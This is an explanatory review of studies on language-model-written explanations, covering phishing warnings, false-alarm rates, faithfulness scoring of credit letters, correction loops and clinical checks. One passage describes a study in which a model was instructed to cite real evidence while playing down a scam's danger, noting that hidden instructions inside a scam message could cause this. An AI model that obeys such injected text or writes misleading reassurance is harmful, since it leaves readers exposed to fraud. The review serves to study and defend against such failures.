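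The warnings contained 2.7 reasons on average, and a user reads the whole warning. The 52 wrong reasons were spread over between 13 and 52 of the 500 warnings, so between 3% and 10% of warnings contained at least one wrong reason.

"Correct" here means only that an explanation is true of the page. It may not match Google's reasons for flagging the site, because PhishXplain has no information about them. Like GPT-4V in the mole experiment, it looks for reasons to support a verdict it has already received. That does little harm on confirmed phishing sites, the only kind tested. It is unknown how PhishXplain would explain a harmless site that Google had flagged by mistake, but several of the features it looks for, such as poor design and an unusual login request, also occur on honest sites.

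Saha Roy and colleagues also tested the warnings on 150 people. Half saw four phishing sites with PhishXplain's warnings, and the other half saw the same sites with Google's standard message. Everyone then judged eight new sites that had no warnings.

| Type of site | Correct after PhishXplain warnings | Correct after standard warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Four phishing sites | 87% | 60% |
| Four harmless sites | 74% | 65% |

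The improvement on phishing sites is statistically significant and large, and people with little knowledge of security gained the most. The difference on harmless sites could be due to chance (p = 0.055).

This is good evidence that specific reasons can teach people what to look for, at least for half an hour. The researchers made learning easier by choosing test sites with the same kinds of features as those described in the warnings. Participants only had to explain why each site was dangerous, so the study did not measure whether anyone obeyed a warning. The standard message also had no annotated screenshot, so the pictures may account for part of the gain. Nobody in the study read free text, so it doesn't show whether templates are the better choice.

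### Free text: how APOLLO judges and explains an email

Desolda and colleagues' tool, APOLLO, relies on a language model for both the judgement and the explanation. A program first reduces the email to its text and header data. It then looks up the first link on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from dozens of security scanners, and finds the country where the linked site is hosted. The program sends all this to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with a first prompt that requests a verdict, a probability, any persuasion tricks in the email and three to five features that support the verdict.

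If the verdict is phishing, the model receives a second prompt to write a message of at most 50 words about the most relevant feature. The message has to describe the feature, explain the hazard and state the consequences. The prompt doesn't fix the wording, but it provides no way to express doubt.

APOLLO's text adapts to emails that no list of features covers. But the text is APOLLO's explanation of its own verdict, so nobody can check it against the actual reasons, and a single error in the input can affect both the verdict and the explanation.

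Desolda and colleagues tested the effect of such errors using 4,000 emails, half of them phishing. They simulated the scanner results to control their accuracy.

| Information about the link | Emails judged correctly | Phishing emails missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.5% |
| No scanner had a verdict yet | 94.9% | 9.9% |
| Scanners were right | 99.9% | 0% |
| Scanners were wrong | about 45% | 10–11% |

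When the scanners were wrong, GPT-4o flagged practically all of the 2,000 harmless emails. The reported figures imply this, because the phishing emails it caught account for all of its correct answers. Six false "malicious" votes and no "harmless" votes were enough to produce this result. The researchers describe the model as cautious and robust because it still caught most phishing, but the share of phishing it missed rose about sevenfold.

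Scanners rarely fail this badly, so the last row is a stress test. The second row is more realistic, because scanners often have no verdict in the first hours of an attack. GPT-4o seems to have treated the absence of malicious verdicts as a sign of safety. The researchers recommend leaving such empty results out of the prompt.

No warnings were generated for these 4,000 emails, so it is unknown what GPT-4o would have written about the harmless ones. But the second prompt would have required it to give a phishing feature, a hazard and a consequence for each harmless email.

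Desolda and colleagues showed 20 people four emails with warnings written by GPT-4 Turbo, a slightly older model. Participants found the warnings very easy to understand, with average ratings of 4.75 to 4.9 out of 5, and rated them higher than hand-written and browser warnings from an earlier study.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Different people had rated the earlier warnings, which described different features. With this many statistical comparisons, some differences would appear by chance. Participants also knew that the emails had been flagged as dangerous, and they only said what they were meant to do in response to the warning. No one had to decide whether to click on a link while busy with something else.

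One of the four emails was a genuine message from Facebook. APOLLO had classified it correctly, so the researchers forced it to write a warning. It wrote that the link "points to a different, suspicious website". Participants trusted this warning least, rating it 3.8 out of 5 against 4.05 to 4.25 for the others, but the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that a poor explanation can help users spot a false alarm, though in 62% of answers participants still took the warning to mean that they should not continue to Facebook's own site.

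### The 750-person experiment

Cau and colleagues measured what people did. They first asked each of 13 language models, six commercial and seven open, to write warnings in two styles for two phishing emails and one harmless email. A feature-based warning names something suspicious, such as a link that consists only of numbers. A counterfactual warning describes what would have made the email count as safe.

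Two researchers read every text and gave a model up to three more attempts if it invented something or stopped partway. Llama 3.2 1B failed every time. After further inspection, the researchers dropped Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose warnings were vague or contained fabrications. For the fake Amazon email, it told readers to look for "strange parts" in the name of an email address, although the problem was the link. Llama 3.1 8B wrote that ".com" names usually belong to other types of companies, which is false. The researchers also dropped Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B, which would not explain why the harmless email was dangerous. They chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, which are now well behind current models.

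The participants believed they were testing a new email program and worked through 14 emails. A warning appeared if they clicked the link in either of the two phishing emails or in one particular harmless email. They could then turn back or click through. There were five groups of 150 people. Four groups each read warnings from a different combination of model and style, and the fifth read feature-based warnings written by experts. The table shows how often people clicked through. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the reported averages.

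| Warning text | Phishing links | Harmless link |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, feature-based | about 10% | 9.8% |
| Claude, feature-based | 7.5% | about 14% |
| Llama, feature-based | 14.6% | 14.4% |
| Claude, counterfactual | 10.3% | 10.0% (both counterfactual groups together) |
| Llama, counterfactual | about 14% | 10.0% (both counterfactual groups together) |

Claude's feature-based text looks best, with the fewest clicks on phishing links and nearly twice as many on the harmless one, but the differences between the four model-written conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.073 for phishing links). The paper also gives a click rate on phishing links of 8.9% for Claude in a different analysis.

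Cau and colleagues' experiment does not establish that Claude's warnings protect people as well as the experts' do. They draw that conclusion because the difference was not significant, but the experiment could have missed a substantial one. Over all three emails, people clicked through 9.4% of Claude's warnings and 9.9% of the experts'. These percentages imply roughly 310 warnings in each group, which gives a 95% interval for the difference from about 5 percentage points lower with Claude's text to about 4 points higher. At the upper limit, people would click through 14% of Claude's warnings instead of 10%. To show that the model's text is no worse, researchers would have to decide in advance how many extra clicks they could accept, such as two per 100 warnings, and then rule out a larger increase.

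The groups were not fully comparable either. The data for the experts' warnings came from the earlier study by Greco and colleagues, so participants were not randomly assigned to read the experts' warnings or a model's. Any difference between the participants in the two studies, or in how they had learned to treat phishing by the time they took part, would affect the comparison. There was also no group without reasons, so the experiment did not measure how much protection any of the texts gave.

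People also approved every text before participants saw it. Everyone in a given model-written condition read the same three messages, so these were closer to fixed warnings drafted by a model than to text written live. The experiment supports using a model to draft a library of warnings for experts to correct. It gives little support for sending users text that no one has read, and Cau and colleagues recommend automatic checks before anyone does so.

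Some errors remained after approval. In their counterfactual warnings about the fake Amazon email, both models wrote that an address ending in ".com" would have been safe. Anyone can register a ".com" address, so a reader who remembered this rule would trust many phishing sites. The models had been prompted to explain what would have made the email safe, which encouraged the mistake because fixing a single suspicious feature is rarely enough.

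People rated Llama's warnings as easier to understand than the experts', and the difference was significant in both styles. Yet they clicked on phishing links at least as often after reading Llama's warnings as after reading the experts'. Cau and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that Llama's plain, neutral sentences made the danger seem smaller, while Claude spelled out consequences such as a stolen account. The explanation is plausible but rests on differences in clicks that may be due to chance. Among readers of the counterfactual warnings, people who said they understood the text better clicked less. Even so, developers can't rely on clarity ratings instead of measuring behavior.

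For the harmless email, a higher click-through rate is better, as the researchers state in their methods, because someone who clicks through has correctly overruled a false alarm. But they later recommend counterfactual warnings where false alarms are common, because fewer people clicked through those warnings (10.0% against 14.1%). By their own definition that is the worse result, although this difference wasn't significant either.

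### Most warnings may be about harmless emails

One in three warnings in this experiment was a false alarm. The tests of PhishXplain included no false alarms. In a real inbox, false alarms can easily outnumber correct warnings. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails, of which 1% are malicious, and its filter catches 99% of the malicious emails and wrongly flags 3% of the others. The filter would issue 99 correct warnings and 297 false ones (3% of 9,900), so three in four warnings would have to explain a danger that doesn't exist.

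| Harmless emails flagged | False warnings | Correct warnings | Share of warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 3% | 297 | 99 | 75% |
| 20% | 1,980 | 99 | 95% |

These shares depend mostly on how many harmless emails the filter flags, because harmless emails outnumber malicious ones 99 to 1. Catching the last malicious email would hardly change them. Without outside information, APOLLO is 97% accurate but flags 3.7% of harmless emails. With 1% of emails malicious, about four in five of its warnings would be false.

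The 20% row is plausible. Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *CyberCane*, set several standard detectors to flag no more than 1% of harmless messages in older public collections of email. On a newer collection, the same detectors flagged 20% to 23% of harmless messages. They could still tell phishing from harmless mail quite well, but the old threshold no longer suited the new mail. The researchers' own detector, which scores an email by its resemblance to known phishing, flagged 5.4% of harmless messages and caught 86% of the phishing. Even at those rates, about six in seven warnings would be false in the company described above.

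Cau and colleagues advise developers to have the model state severe consequences, such as data theft, so that readers take the risk seriously. In the company above, employees would then receive three frightening messages about harmless emails for every one about a real attack. They might miss an invoice or an appointment, and they would learn that alarming warnings are usually wrong. The experiment couldn't measure this, because nobody received warnings day after day.

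### Should a model have to find a reason?

Cau and colleagues needed a warning about a harmless email to study false alarms, so they couldn't use Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.2 90B, which refused to write one. For a developer, that refusal could be valuable, because a model that finds nothing suspicious in a flagged email may be right. The models that complied had to present an ordinary link to Facebook as a trick, and Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two chosen models, called the genuine Facebook address an imitation.

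The experiment included only one harmless email, so it can't show how reliable such refusals are. The models may have refused because the email was harmless or because of something else in the prompt. To find out, a developer would need to count refusals across many flagged emails, both harmless and harmful.

Suppose a model found no reason for 60% of the false alarms and 2% of the real attacks (both rates are invented). In the company with 396 warnings, it would give no explanation for about 180 emails, of which two would be phishing. Of the remaining warnings, 55% would be false, compared with 75% before.

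The developer should not simply release those 180 emails, because two of them are attacks, and criminals would soon learn to write emails in which the model finds nothing. A fixed message would suit these cases: "Our filter flagged this email, but we found no specific sign of fraud. Check the sender before you open the link." This message is true whether or not the email is dangerous, and the model doesn't have to invent anything.

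Some developers of medical tools already let the model give no warning. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a study of patient records in Britain's public health service, uses a prompt that instructs the model to return an empty list if it finds no problem. Under this prompt, a problem calls for action only if the patient's records document it, the risk is substantial and current, and a specific step would resolve it. The prompt also lists things that don't need action, such as interactions that are only theoretical at the patient's dose.

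Allowing the model to report nothing doesn't help when it has an accurate but irrelevant reason for a warning. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) describes a system that flagged ordinary saline as a mismatch with the patient's condition. Hospitals use saline to dissolve drugs and flush tubes, but the package leaflet doesn't list these uses as treatments, so checking the model's reason against the leaflet would have confirmed it. The practical remedy is a list of exceptions written by people who know the ward.

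The same system found most of the risks for patients with special needs, such as those with weak kidneys, while the rule-based system found none, because information about these needs is usually in doctors' notes and not in database fields. However, broader detection can also produce more questionable warnings. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, the model flagged more interactions among intensive-care patients than UpToDate, a widely used reference tool, but with lower specificity, meaning that it more often flagged combinations that UpToDate did not. Some of these interactions may have been real, since reference tools disagree with one another, but a doctor would have to read all the warnings.

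### Free wording with fixed facts

Between templates and completely free text, developers have a middle option, which is to let a language model write the explanation and have a program check its claims. CyberCane's detector reaches its verdict on an email before the model writes the explanation, so a bad explanation can't change the verdict. The model labels each claim by type, and a program can then compare the claims with stored evidence. A phrase quoted from the email must occur in it, a claim about the link must agree with what the detector recorded, and the model may name a type of attack only if the email meets every condition in the definition of that attack. The program then marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. A developer could remove the bad claims or send the text back to the model for correction.

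*MARD* applies a similar idea to drug interactions. The model has to state the mechanism and the direction of the effect in a fixed format, so that a program can compare them with DrugBank, a reference database. Getting the direction wrong is dangerous. If one drug raises the level of another in the blood, the doctor may need to lower the dose, and a warning with the direction reversed would suggest raising it.

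Checks like these confirm the facts in a warning but may miss how the text interprets them. An, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Misleading*, instructed GPT-5.2 to write explanations that mentioned the suspicious parts of a scam message while playing down the danger. In one example, a message claims that the reader's bank account has been suspended and asks for an update. The explanation mentions both, then suggests they may be part of a routine security procedure.

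Twenty-eight people rated explanations of 18 such messages. When the text played down the danger, they gave it 3.66 out of 5 for referring to specific evidence but only 3.00 for helpfulness. GPT-5.4, used as an automatic judge, gave similar texts 3.44 for evidence and the lowest possible score for helpfulness. The helpfulness scores from both people and the model pointed to a problem, but a developer who checked only whether the explanation cited real evidence could have approved it. The researchers produced these texts on purpose, so the study doesn't show how often a model would write them unprompted. They suggest it could happen if a scam message contained hidden instructions to the model, or if a developer asked for a reassuring tone.

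A template has an advantage here, because people have written the sentence that interprets the evidence. The model can choose the wrong sentence, but it can't turn a warning about a suspended account into reassurance. A developer could keep this protection and still let the model describe in its own words what is unusual about an email, while the verdict, the advice and the statement of risk stay fixed. For the Amazon email, the model might write that the link leads to amazonservices.com.cz, and the program would add advice that people have approved and that does little harm even when the alarm is false: "Don't sign in through this link. Type the shop's address yourself."

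## Checking an explanation against the prediction it describes

When a language model explains another model's prediction, a table already holds the correct values, directions and order of importance. A program can easily compare two tables but can't compare a table with prose, so developers use a second language model, called an extractor, to turn the explanation back into a table.

### The procedure

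1. Before any text exists, the program stores each input's value, its SHAP value and its rank (by size, ignoring direction). It also stores what a positive SHAP value means, because +0.12 is bad news if the model predicts default and good news if it predicts repayment.
2. The language model writes the explanation.
3. The extractor receives the explanation and a short description of each input. For every input that the text mentions, it lists the claimed value, direction and rank, and it enters "none" for anything the text leaves open.
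4. Ordinary code compares this list with the stored values.
5. A person reads every text that has a mismatch.

The extractor doesn't receive the stored values, because it might copy them instead of reading the letter. A person has to check the mismatches because the extractor sometimes misreads a correct letter and some letters are too vague to score.

### Value, sign and rank accuracy

The comparison produces separate scores for values, signs (directions) and ranks. All three use the same formula:

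accuracy = claims that match the source / claims that the text makes

Suppose the applicant with the 48-month loan receives this letter: "Your low account balance counted most against you, followed by the 48-month term you asked for. Your 'critical' credit history also counted against you." The table lists the letter's claims, with the stored answer in brackets where the two differ.

| Input | Value | Direction | Rank |
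|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length | 48 months | against her | 2 (should be 1) |
| Account balance | low | against her | 1 (should be 2) |
| Credit history | "critical" | against her (should be in her favour) | 3 |
| **Accuracy** | **3/3** | **2/3** | **1/3** |

The letter gets its lowest score for swapping two reasons, which is its least serious mistake. The swap counts as two errors because it puts both reasons in the wrong place. But the loan length and the balance both counted against her, by similar amounts (0.12 and 0.08), so if she works on her balance first, she is still addressing something that hurt her application.

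The sign error is much worse for someone deciding what to change. She would try to fix the one input that was lowering her risk score, and the change could raise the score. She also has no way to notice the mistake. If the letter had instead given a wrong value, such as a 60-month term, she would probably have spotted it, because she knows what she asked for.

Averaging the three scores hides this difference. A letter whose only fault is the swap would average 78%, while one whose only fault is the reversed credit history would average 89%. A developer who compared two systems by this average could pick the more harmful one. It is safer to report the scores separately and hold back any letter with a sign error.

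Researchers also disagree about how to score items the text doesn't mention. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, who developed these scores for model-written explanations, leave unstated values out of the calculation. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, count unstated items as correct, so a letter that gives no values gets full marks. If a letter gives only one of three values and gets it wrong, its value accuracy is 0/1 under the older rule and 2/3 under the newer one.

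Neither rule reliably catches omissions. A letter that correctly describes the loan length and the balance, in the right order, scores 100% on every measure even if it never mentions the credit history. Invented claims can also go undetected, because Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues drop any claim about an input that the prediction model doesn't use. A sentence about "two missed payments last year" would therefore not lower any of the scores. A developer also needs to count the important inputs that the text leaves out and the claims that have no counterpart in the table.

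Many letters can contain errors even when most individual claims are correct. He and Martens started from 100 explanations that each covered four inputs. The resulting texts had 99% of values, 96% of signs and 90% of ranks right, but 31 of the 100 contained at least one mistake. Each applicant reads a whole letter, so the share of letters without errors is more useful than the share of correct claims.

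### How researchers developed and tested the scores

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues published the method in December 2024. They had four language models explain the prediction for each of 60 cases from three datasets, which covered students' grades, football awards and German loans. They used GPT-4o as the extractor.

The extractor was tested on 60 explanations that GPT-4o wrote after the SHAP values had been shuffled among the inputs, so that the explanations would contradict the true table. It found errors in all 60. But shuffling usually puts several errors into an explanation, and the extractor needed to catch only one, so an explanation with a single reversed sign would be a harder test.

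The researchers then wrote 60 explanations themselves. The extractor flagged eight. Seven of these contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording, and one was fine. The researchers assumed that the other 52 were correct because the extractor had missed nothing in the shuffled texts. So this test shows that false alarms were rare, but adds little evidence of how often the extractor misses an error. A developer can measure that directly by reversing one sign in each of a few hundred correct letters and counting how many the extractor catches. The developer also needs this catch rate to correct the error rate that the checker reports.

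With a detailed prompt, the four models got 96% to almost 100% of signs and 82% to 98% of ranks right. With a short prompt that contained the same data but no instruction to state each input's direction and importance, sign accuracy fell to between 77% and 92%. Some texts lost points for being vague rather than false, but an applicant can't use a vague letter either. These models are now old. Accuracy varies between current models, and Van den Bulck and colleagues found that it also varies between social groups.

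In one experiment, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave models false tables with every sign and the order of importance reversed, so that a model might have to explain why scoring five goals had hurt a team's chances of an award. A model that copied the false table faithfully would match almost none of the signs in the true one. The models matched between 15% and 31% of them, because they had changed signs back to what a reader would expect. In the data on students, this happened most often with the number of classes a student had failed before.

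Sign errors therefore probably cluster in the cases where the truth is surprising. Suppose that 5% of the signs in a bank's letters are counterintuitive, and that the language model reverses 30% of those but no others. Its overall sign accuracy would be 98.5%, even though applicants would receive nearly a third of the counterintuitive reasons with the wrong sign. The reversed tables were more absurd than most real ones, so the true rate may be well below 30%. Still, a bank should list the inputs that often have the opposite effect from what people expect, such as the "critical" credit history, and calculate sign accuracy for them separately.

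Scoring how closely an explanation resembles one written by a person is a poor substitute for checking it against the prediction. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues compared explanations with versions they had written by hand, converting both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Typical similarity was 0.92 to 0.93, where 1 means identical. Reversing all the signs and the order of importance lowered it by about 0.01 at most, because "helped you" and "hurt you" are only a few words in a long text.

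### Reasons that the table cannot confirm

The three scores don't cover the assumptions a language model adds about why an input mattered, such as a remark that long loans are risky "because borrowers' circumstances can change". Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had the extractor copy each assumption as a separate sentence, then looked for an automatic way to judge it.

They proposed perplexity, which measures how unexpected a sentence is to a language model. If the model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words of a sentence (strictly, to fragments of words), then

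perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model assigned every word in a sentence a probability of one in ten, the sentence's perplexity would be 10. A low perplexity means the sentence resembles text the model has seen before. For Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

Perplexity worked as a measure on sentences that people had altered. It rose for 42 of the 47 assumptions that the researchers rewrote to make them unreasonable. It failed on the explanations that models wrote from the reversed tables. For two of the four models, the assumptions in these explanations had lower perplexity than those in the truthful ones. When the models had to justify a false claim, they apparently found a justification that sounded natural. He and Martens also tried perplexity in a pilot experiment, found the results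 uninformative and dropped it.

The failure is unsurprising because perplexity measures something close to plausibility. A common prejudice about young borrowers would easily pass a perplexity check, while an unusual but correct point about credit histories might not. Spelling and odd phrasing also affect the score.

For a letter to an applicant, the simpler options are to forbid such additions or to have the model choose from sentences that experts have approved. A scoring model with 20 inputs would need about 40 sentences, one for each direction of each input. Even an approved sentence gives only general background. For example, borrowers' circumstances may well change over four years, but the table doesn't show that this is why the scoring model treats long loans as risky.

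### Sending errors back for correction

A program that can find errors can also return them to the language model for correction. He and Martens built five versions of such a system and tested them on 100 predictions about students, football matches, loans, diabetes and strokes. Each explanation covered the four most important inputs. All versions started from the same drafts, written by an older DeepSeek model. The researchers had generated four sets of drafts and used the worst, to leave room for improvement.

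In every version, an evaluator extracts the claims and compares them with the table, and a writer revises the text. The versions differ in the feedback the writer receives. The table gives the number of explanations the evaluator still flagged when Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, was used for all the roles.

| Design | Feedback to the writer | Drafts | After one revision | After two revisions |
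|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Which input has which kind of error | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Critic | How to correct each error, summarised by a language model | 30 | 13 | 9 |
| Critic-Rule | How to correct each error, in fixed sentences | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| Coherent | As in Critic, plus advice on style | 30 | 20 | 28 |
| Coherent-Rule | As in Critic-Rule, plus advice on style | 30 | 22 | 25 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the first revision, which cleared 24 of the 30 flagged texts in the Basic design. The second revision cleared three more. The loop was also good at removing wrong signs, the most harmful errors. The drafts contained 17 out of 400, and the evaluator found none after two revisions. One draft had described a lack of family support as harmful to a student's chances, although the table showed the opposite.

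Claude did best with the least helpful feedback. The writer always had the SHAP table in its prompt, so a strong model could look up the right answer once it knew where the error was. Other models needed more help. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the Basic design left 14 flagged texts and the Critic design left five, and He and Martens attribute ten of the 14 to unclear feedback. Across all five models tested, the Basic design left 67 flagged texts, Critic 44 and Critic-Rule 42. Fixed sentences are the sensible default, since they work as well as a language model's summary and cost nothing.

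Precise instructions sometimes prevented a correct fix. One draft listed its reasons in the right order but introduced the least important one with "most critically". The evaluator correctly reported a problem with the ranking. The critic then instructed that the sentences be moved, though they were already in the right place, and that nothing else be changed, so the misleading phrase remained through every revision.

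The coherence agent's advice on style introduced new errors. To make a text flow better, it suggested putting all the favourable reasons together, which broke the order of importance. More seriously, it sometimes suggested reversing the direction of an input's effect to agree with common sense. Most of the new errors were in the ranking, and an applicant may find a letter clearer if it groups the reasons for and against her. A developer who wants that layout should change the rule for ranks but keep the rule for signs. Any editing for style should come before the last check.

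When He and Martens ran the Critic-Rule design for nine revisions, most models stopped improving after the second. At the end, the evaluator still flagged 27 texts across the five models, but 23 of these were arguably correct and the evaluator had misread them. Many of these disputes were about rank, because words like "slightly", "minor" and "modest" don't show which of several reasons mattered more. A writer can prevent this with phrases such as "the second most important reason".

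The quality of the first draft mattered more than the number of revisions. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp corrected its own drafts instead of the poor ones, all 100 explanations were faithful after two revisions, once the researchers discounted one misreading by the evaluator. Longer explanations were harder to correct. GPT-5's rank accuracy after two revisions was 83% with eight inputs, compared with 97% with four, though most applicants don't need eight reasons.

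He and Martens also had all five models extract the claims and vote on the result. Voting reduced the number of flagged texts in Claude's Basic design from three to one, and it helped GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B in every design. But it often made DeepSeek's results worse, because weaker models outvoted a better one. DeepSeek alone had extracted the claims correctly from 13 of the 18 texts that the vote got wrong in Claude's systems. A bank might do better to find the model that extracts claims most accurately from its own letters than to combine several.

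Running all five designs on the 100 cases cost €10.70 with Claude, or about two cents per explanation, and €0.60 with DeepSeek, or about a tenth of a cent. Voting raised Claude's cost to about six cents per explanation. These figures don't include the time of the people who read the flagged texts, which would probably cost a bank far more.

The largest uncertainty is how many faulty texts the evaluator approved. He and Martens inspected flagged explanations by hand but didn't look for faults in the approved ones. They considered such cases rare, citing the 60 shuffled texts from 2024. But the same evaluator decided when a text was finished and gave the final score, so any error it missed would stay in the text and not be counted in the results. If it had missed three faulty drafts at the start, a miss rate of 9%, Claude's best system would have left six faulty texts instead of three.

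On the same 100 drafts, the extractors' estimates of rank accuracy ranged from 85% with Llama to 92% with DeepSeek, so a difference of a few points between two products may come from the extractor. A developer who uses a correction loop should have a different model score the final texts and a person read a random sample of those that passed.

### What accuracy scores miss

An explanation can describe a prediction accurately and still be of little use to readers. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues asked nine AI experts and eleven lay people to rate answers to users' questions about credit and diabetes predictions. Each of 20 dialogues had one answer from a fixed template and one from an OpenAI model. The experts rated the templates higher for factual correctness (4.5 out of 5, against 3.8 for the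 model) but lower for usefulness (2.9 against 4.2). Lay people also found the templates less useful (2.5 against 3.9). Measures of value, sign and rank accuracy would have favoured the templates without showing that readers got little from them. However, the templates were rather technical, so better writing might have closed some of the gap in usefulness.

The model did worst on answers based on SHAP values, which the experts rated 2.35 for correctness, compared with 4.55 for the templates. Feustel and colleagues attribute this to the system's bar chart, whose axis had been flipped to help lay users, so that positive bars pointed towards the good outcome. The prompt included an explanation of this, but the model sometimes reverted to the usual meaning. An extraction check can catch such reversals if the stored table and the comparison code use the same convention. Otherwise, it will approve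 the false letters and flag the true ones.

Lay people didn't clearly notice the problem. They rated the SHAP answers 3.3 for correctness and the templates 3.9, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Across all types of explanation, they rated the model's answers slightly more correct than the templates, but that difference could easily be due to chance too (p = 0.42).

The ratings of correctness are weak evidence. On a scale where 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, the three experts who agreed most scored 0.02, and the three lay people who agreed most scored 0.04. The experts agreed somewhat more about the SHAP answers (0.30), but there were only five of those. General impressions of correctness are therefore a poor way to judge an extractor. Giving reviewers the table and asking a narrow question, such as whether the letter presents the credit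 history as helpful or harmful, is better.

Some developers use another language model instead of human raters to evaluate explanations. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. A language model then combines the SHAP values with the patient's notes and medical reference material to write an explanation for clinicians. The paper reports a "human-aligned" score of 0.807 for these explanations, compared with 0.558 for a plain text version of the SHAP values. A language model gave all the scores and no people took part in the evaluation, but the researchers plan to study the system with clinicians next.

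The overall score also hides where the improvement came from.

| What the judge model scored | SHAP values as text | NEURON's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |

The explanations were easier to follow and more convincing, at least to another language model, but their faithfulness to the prediction barely changed.

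Two other measures show why counting the inputs a text mentions isn't enough. NEURON's explanations mentioned inputs that accounted for 94% of the total influence in the SHAP table, but they gave the name, value and direction correctly for only 72% of the items they were supposed to cover. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since the first gives more weight to influential inputs. The researchers also recalculated the SHAP values for each comparison, which could have created a few mismatches. Even so, a developer who looked only at the 94% would overrate the system.

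Chandrasekaran and colleagues found fabrications even though the prompt set strict rules and program code wrote some of the factual sections in advance. In some runs with a small model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, the text indicated that a patient was receiving the heart drugs dobutamine and dopamine when the data showed otherwise. A score that rewards mentions could give the text credit for this error. Value accuracy would detect it, as long as the extractor records whether the patient received each drug. Neither score would detect the outside information that the models sometimes added, because the table contained nothing to compare it with.

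### When the table itself is wrong

All these checks assume that the SHAP table is correct. If the table misrepresents the prediction model, an explanation that is faithful to the table will repeat the error and still get a perfect score. With the reversed tables, for example, an explanation saying that five goals had hurt a team's chances would have scored 100%, while one that restored the true direction would have lost points.

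In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) describe a system that detects faults in electrical power networks and uses a language model to explain the results to people without technical training. They report a "fidelity" score of 1.00 and conclude that the explanations are faithful. But this score measures whether the SHAP values add up to the neural network's prediction. It doesn't assess the language model's text, which could still misdescribe that prediction.

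A sum that matches the prediction doesn't establish that each SHAP value belongs to the right input. If a programming error swapped the loan applicant's values for loan length (+0.12) and credit history (−0.05), the sum would still match and the fidelity would still be perfect. The applicant would read in the letter that her long loan had helped her and that her credit history was the main problem.

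The ranking may also depend on small random variations in the data. Chandrasekaran and colleagues made slight random changes to the inputs of one of their models and compared the most influential inputs before and after. The overlap averaged 0.75, where 1 means identical lists. Replacing one reason on a list of three gives an overlap of 0.5, because the two lists share two of four distinct reasons. So the "main reasons" in a letter can change when a measurement shifts slightly, and checking each version of the letter against its table would reveal no error.

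A table can describe a prediction correctly even when the prediction is wrong. Nanduri and colleagues include an example that their neural network misclassified. The SHAP values start from a baseline of 0.445 and lower the estimate to about zero, which means no fault. Since the network was wrong, there must have been a fault, and a faithful explanation of the prediction would have given an engineer reasons to ignore it.

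For the loan applicant, an accurate letter says that a "critical" credit history helped her. Before the bank sends that sentence, it should find out why its scoring model favours such a history. The pattern may be real, but it could also come from a mislabelled column or from the way the bank selected its past borrowers. If the language model keeps reversing the effect of the same input, that may point to such a problem, so a reviewer should check the scoring model and its data as well as the letters.

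A bank can also test the table directly by calculating the SHAP values with two reasonable comparison groups, such as approved borrowers and all applicants. It can then include in the letter only the inputs whose direction is the same in both. None of the three scores covers advice, so the bank should test advice separately. It should recommend a change only if rerunning the scoring model with that change puts the applicant below the bank's limit.

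## Checking explanations drawn from records and reference texts

Clinical tools often justify a recommendation with facts from a patient's record and a treatment guideline. These sources are prose, sometimes hundreds of pages of it, rather than a table of correct answers, so a reviewer has to find the passage behind each statement before judging whether it is right. Lenders and insurers can check explanations against their case files in the same way, but most of the measurements come from medicine.

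1. Split the explanation into single claims. "His kidneys are healthy, so he can take the full dose" makes two claims, and the second can be false even if the first is true.
2. Find the passage that should support each claim. A claim about the patient needs a passage from his own record, and a claim about treatment needs one from the current guideline.
3. Judge whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it, or doesn't mention it.
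4. Search the source for important facts that the explanation leaves out.
5. Grade each error by the harm it could do.

Reviewers need to handle claims that contradict the source differently from claims that are absent from it. They can confirm a contradiction, which Cossio calls an intrinsic hallucination, by reading a single passage. A claim that seems absent may be in a part of the record that the reviewer overlooked, so the reviewer should search again before counting it as a fabrication.

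The fourth step goes from the source back to the explanation to find facts the explanation left out, and it needs a rule for which omissions count. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), a study of hospital discharge instructions, counts a missing fact only if the patient needed it for safe and effective care.

### A medication explanation with five claims

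Suppose a tool recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, for a man with mild pneumonia. It gives his doctor this explanation: "The chest X-ray shows pneumonia. His oxygen level is normal. His kidney function is normal. The hospital's guideline recommends amoxicillin for mild pneumonia. He had a flu vaccination in October."

| Claim | What the source contains | Judgement | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
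| X-ray shows pneumonia | The radiologist's report of pneumonia | Supported | None |
| Normal oxygen level | A reading of 97% | Supported | None |
| Normal kidney function | A normal blood test from last week | Supported | None |
| Guideline recommends amoxicillin | The recommendation, with an exception for penicillin allergy | Supported | None by itself |
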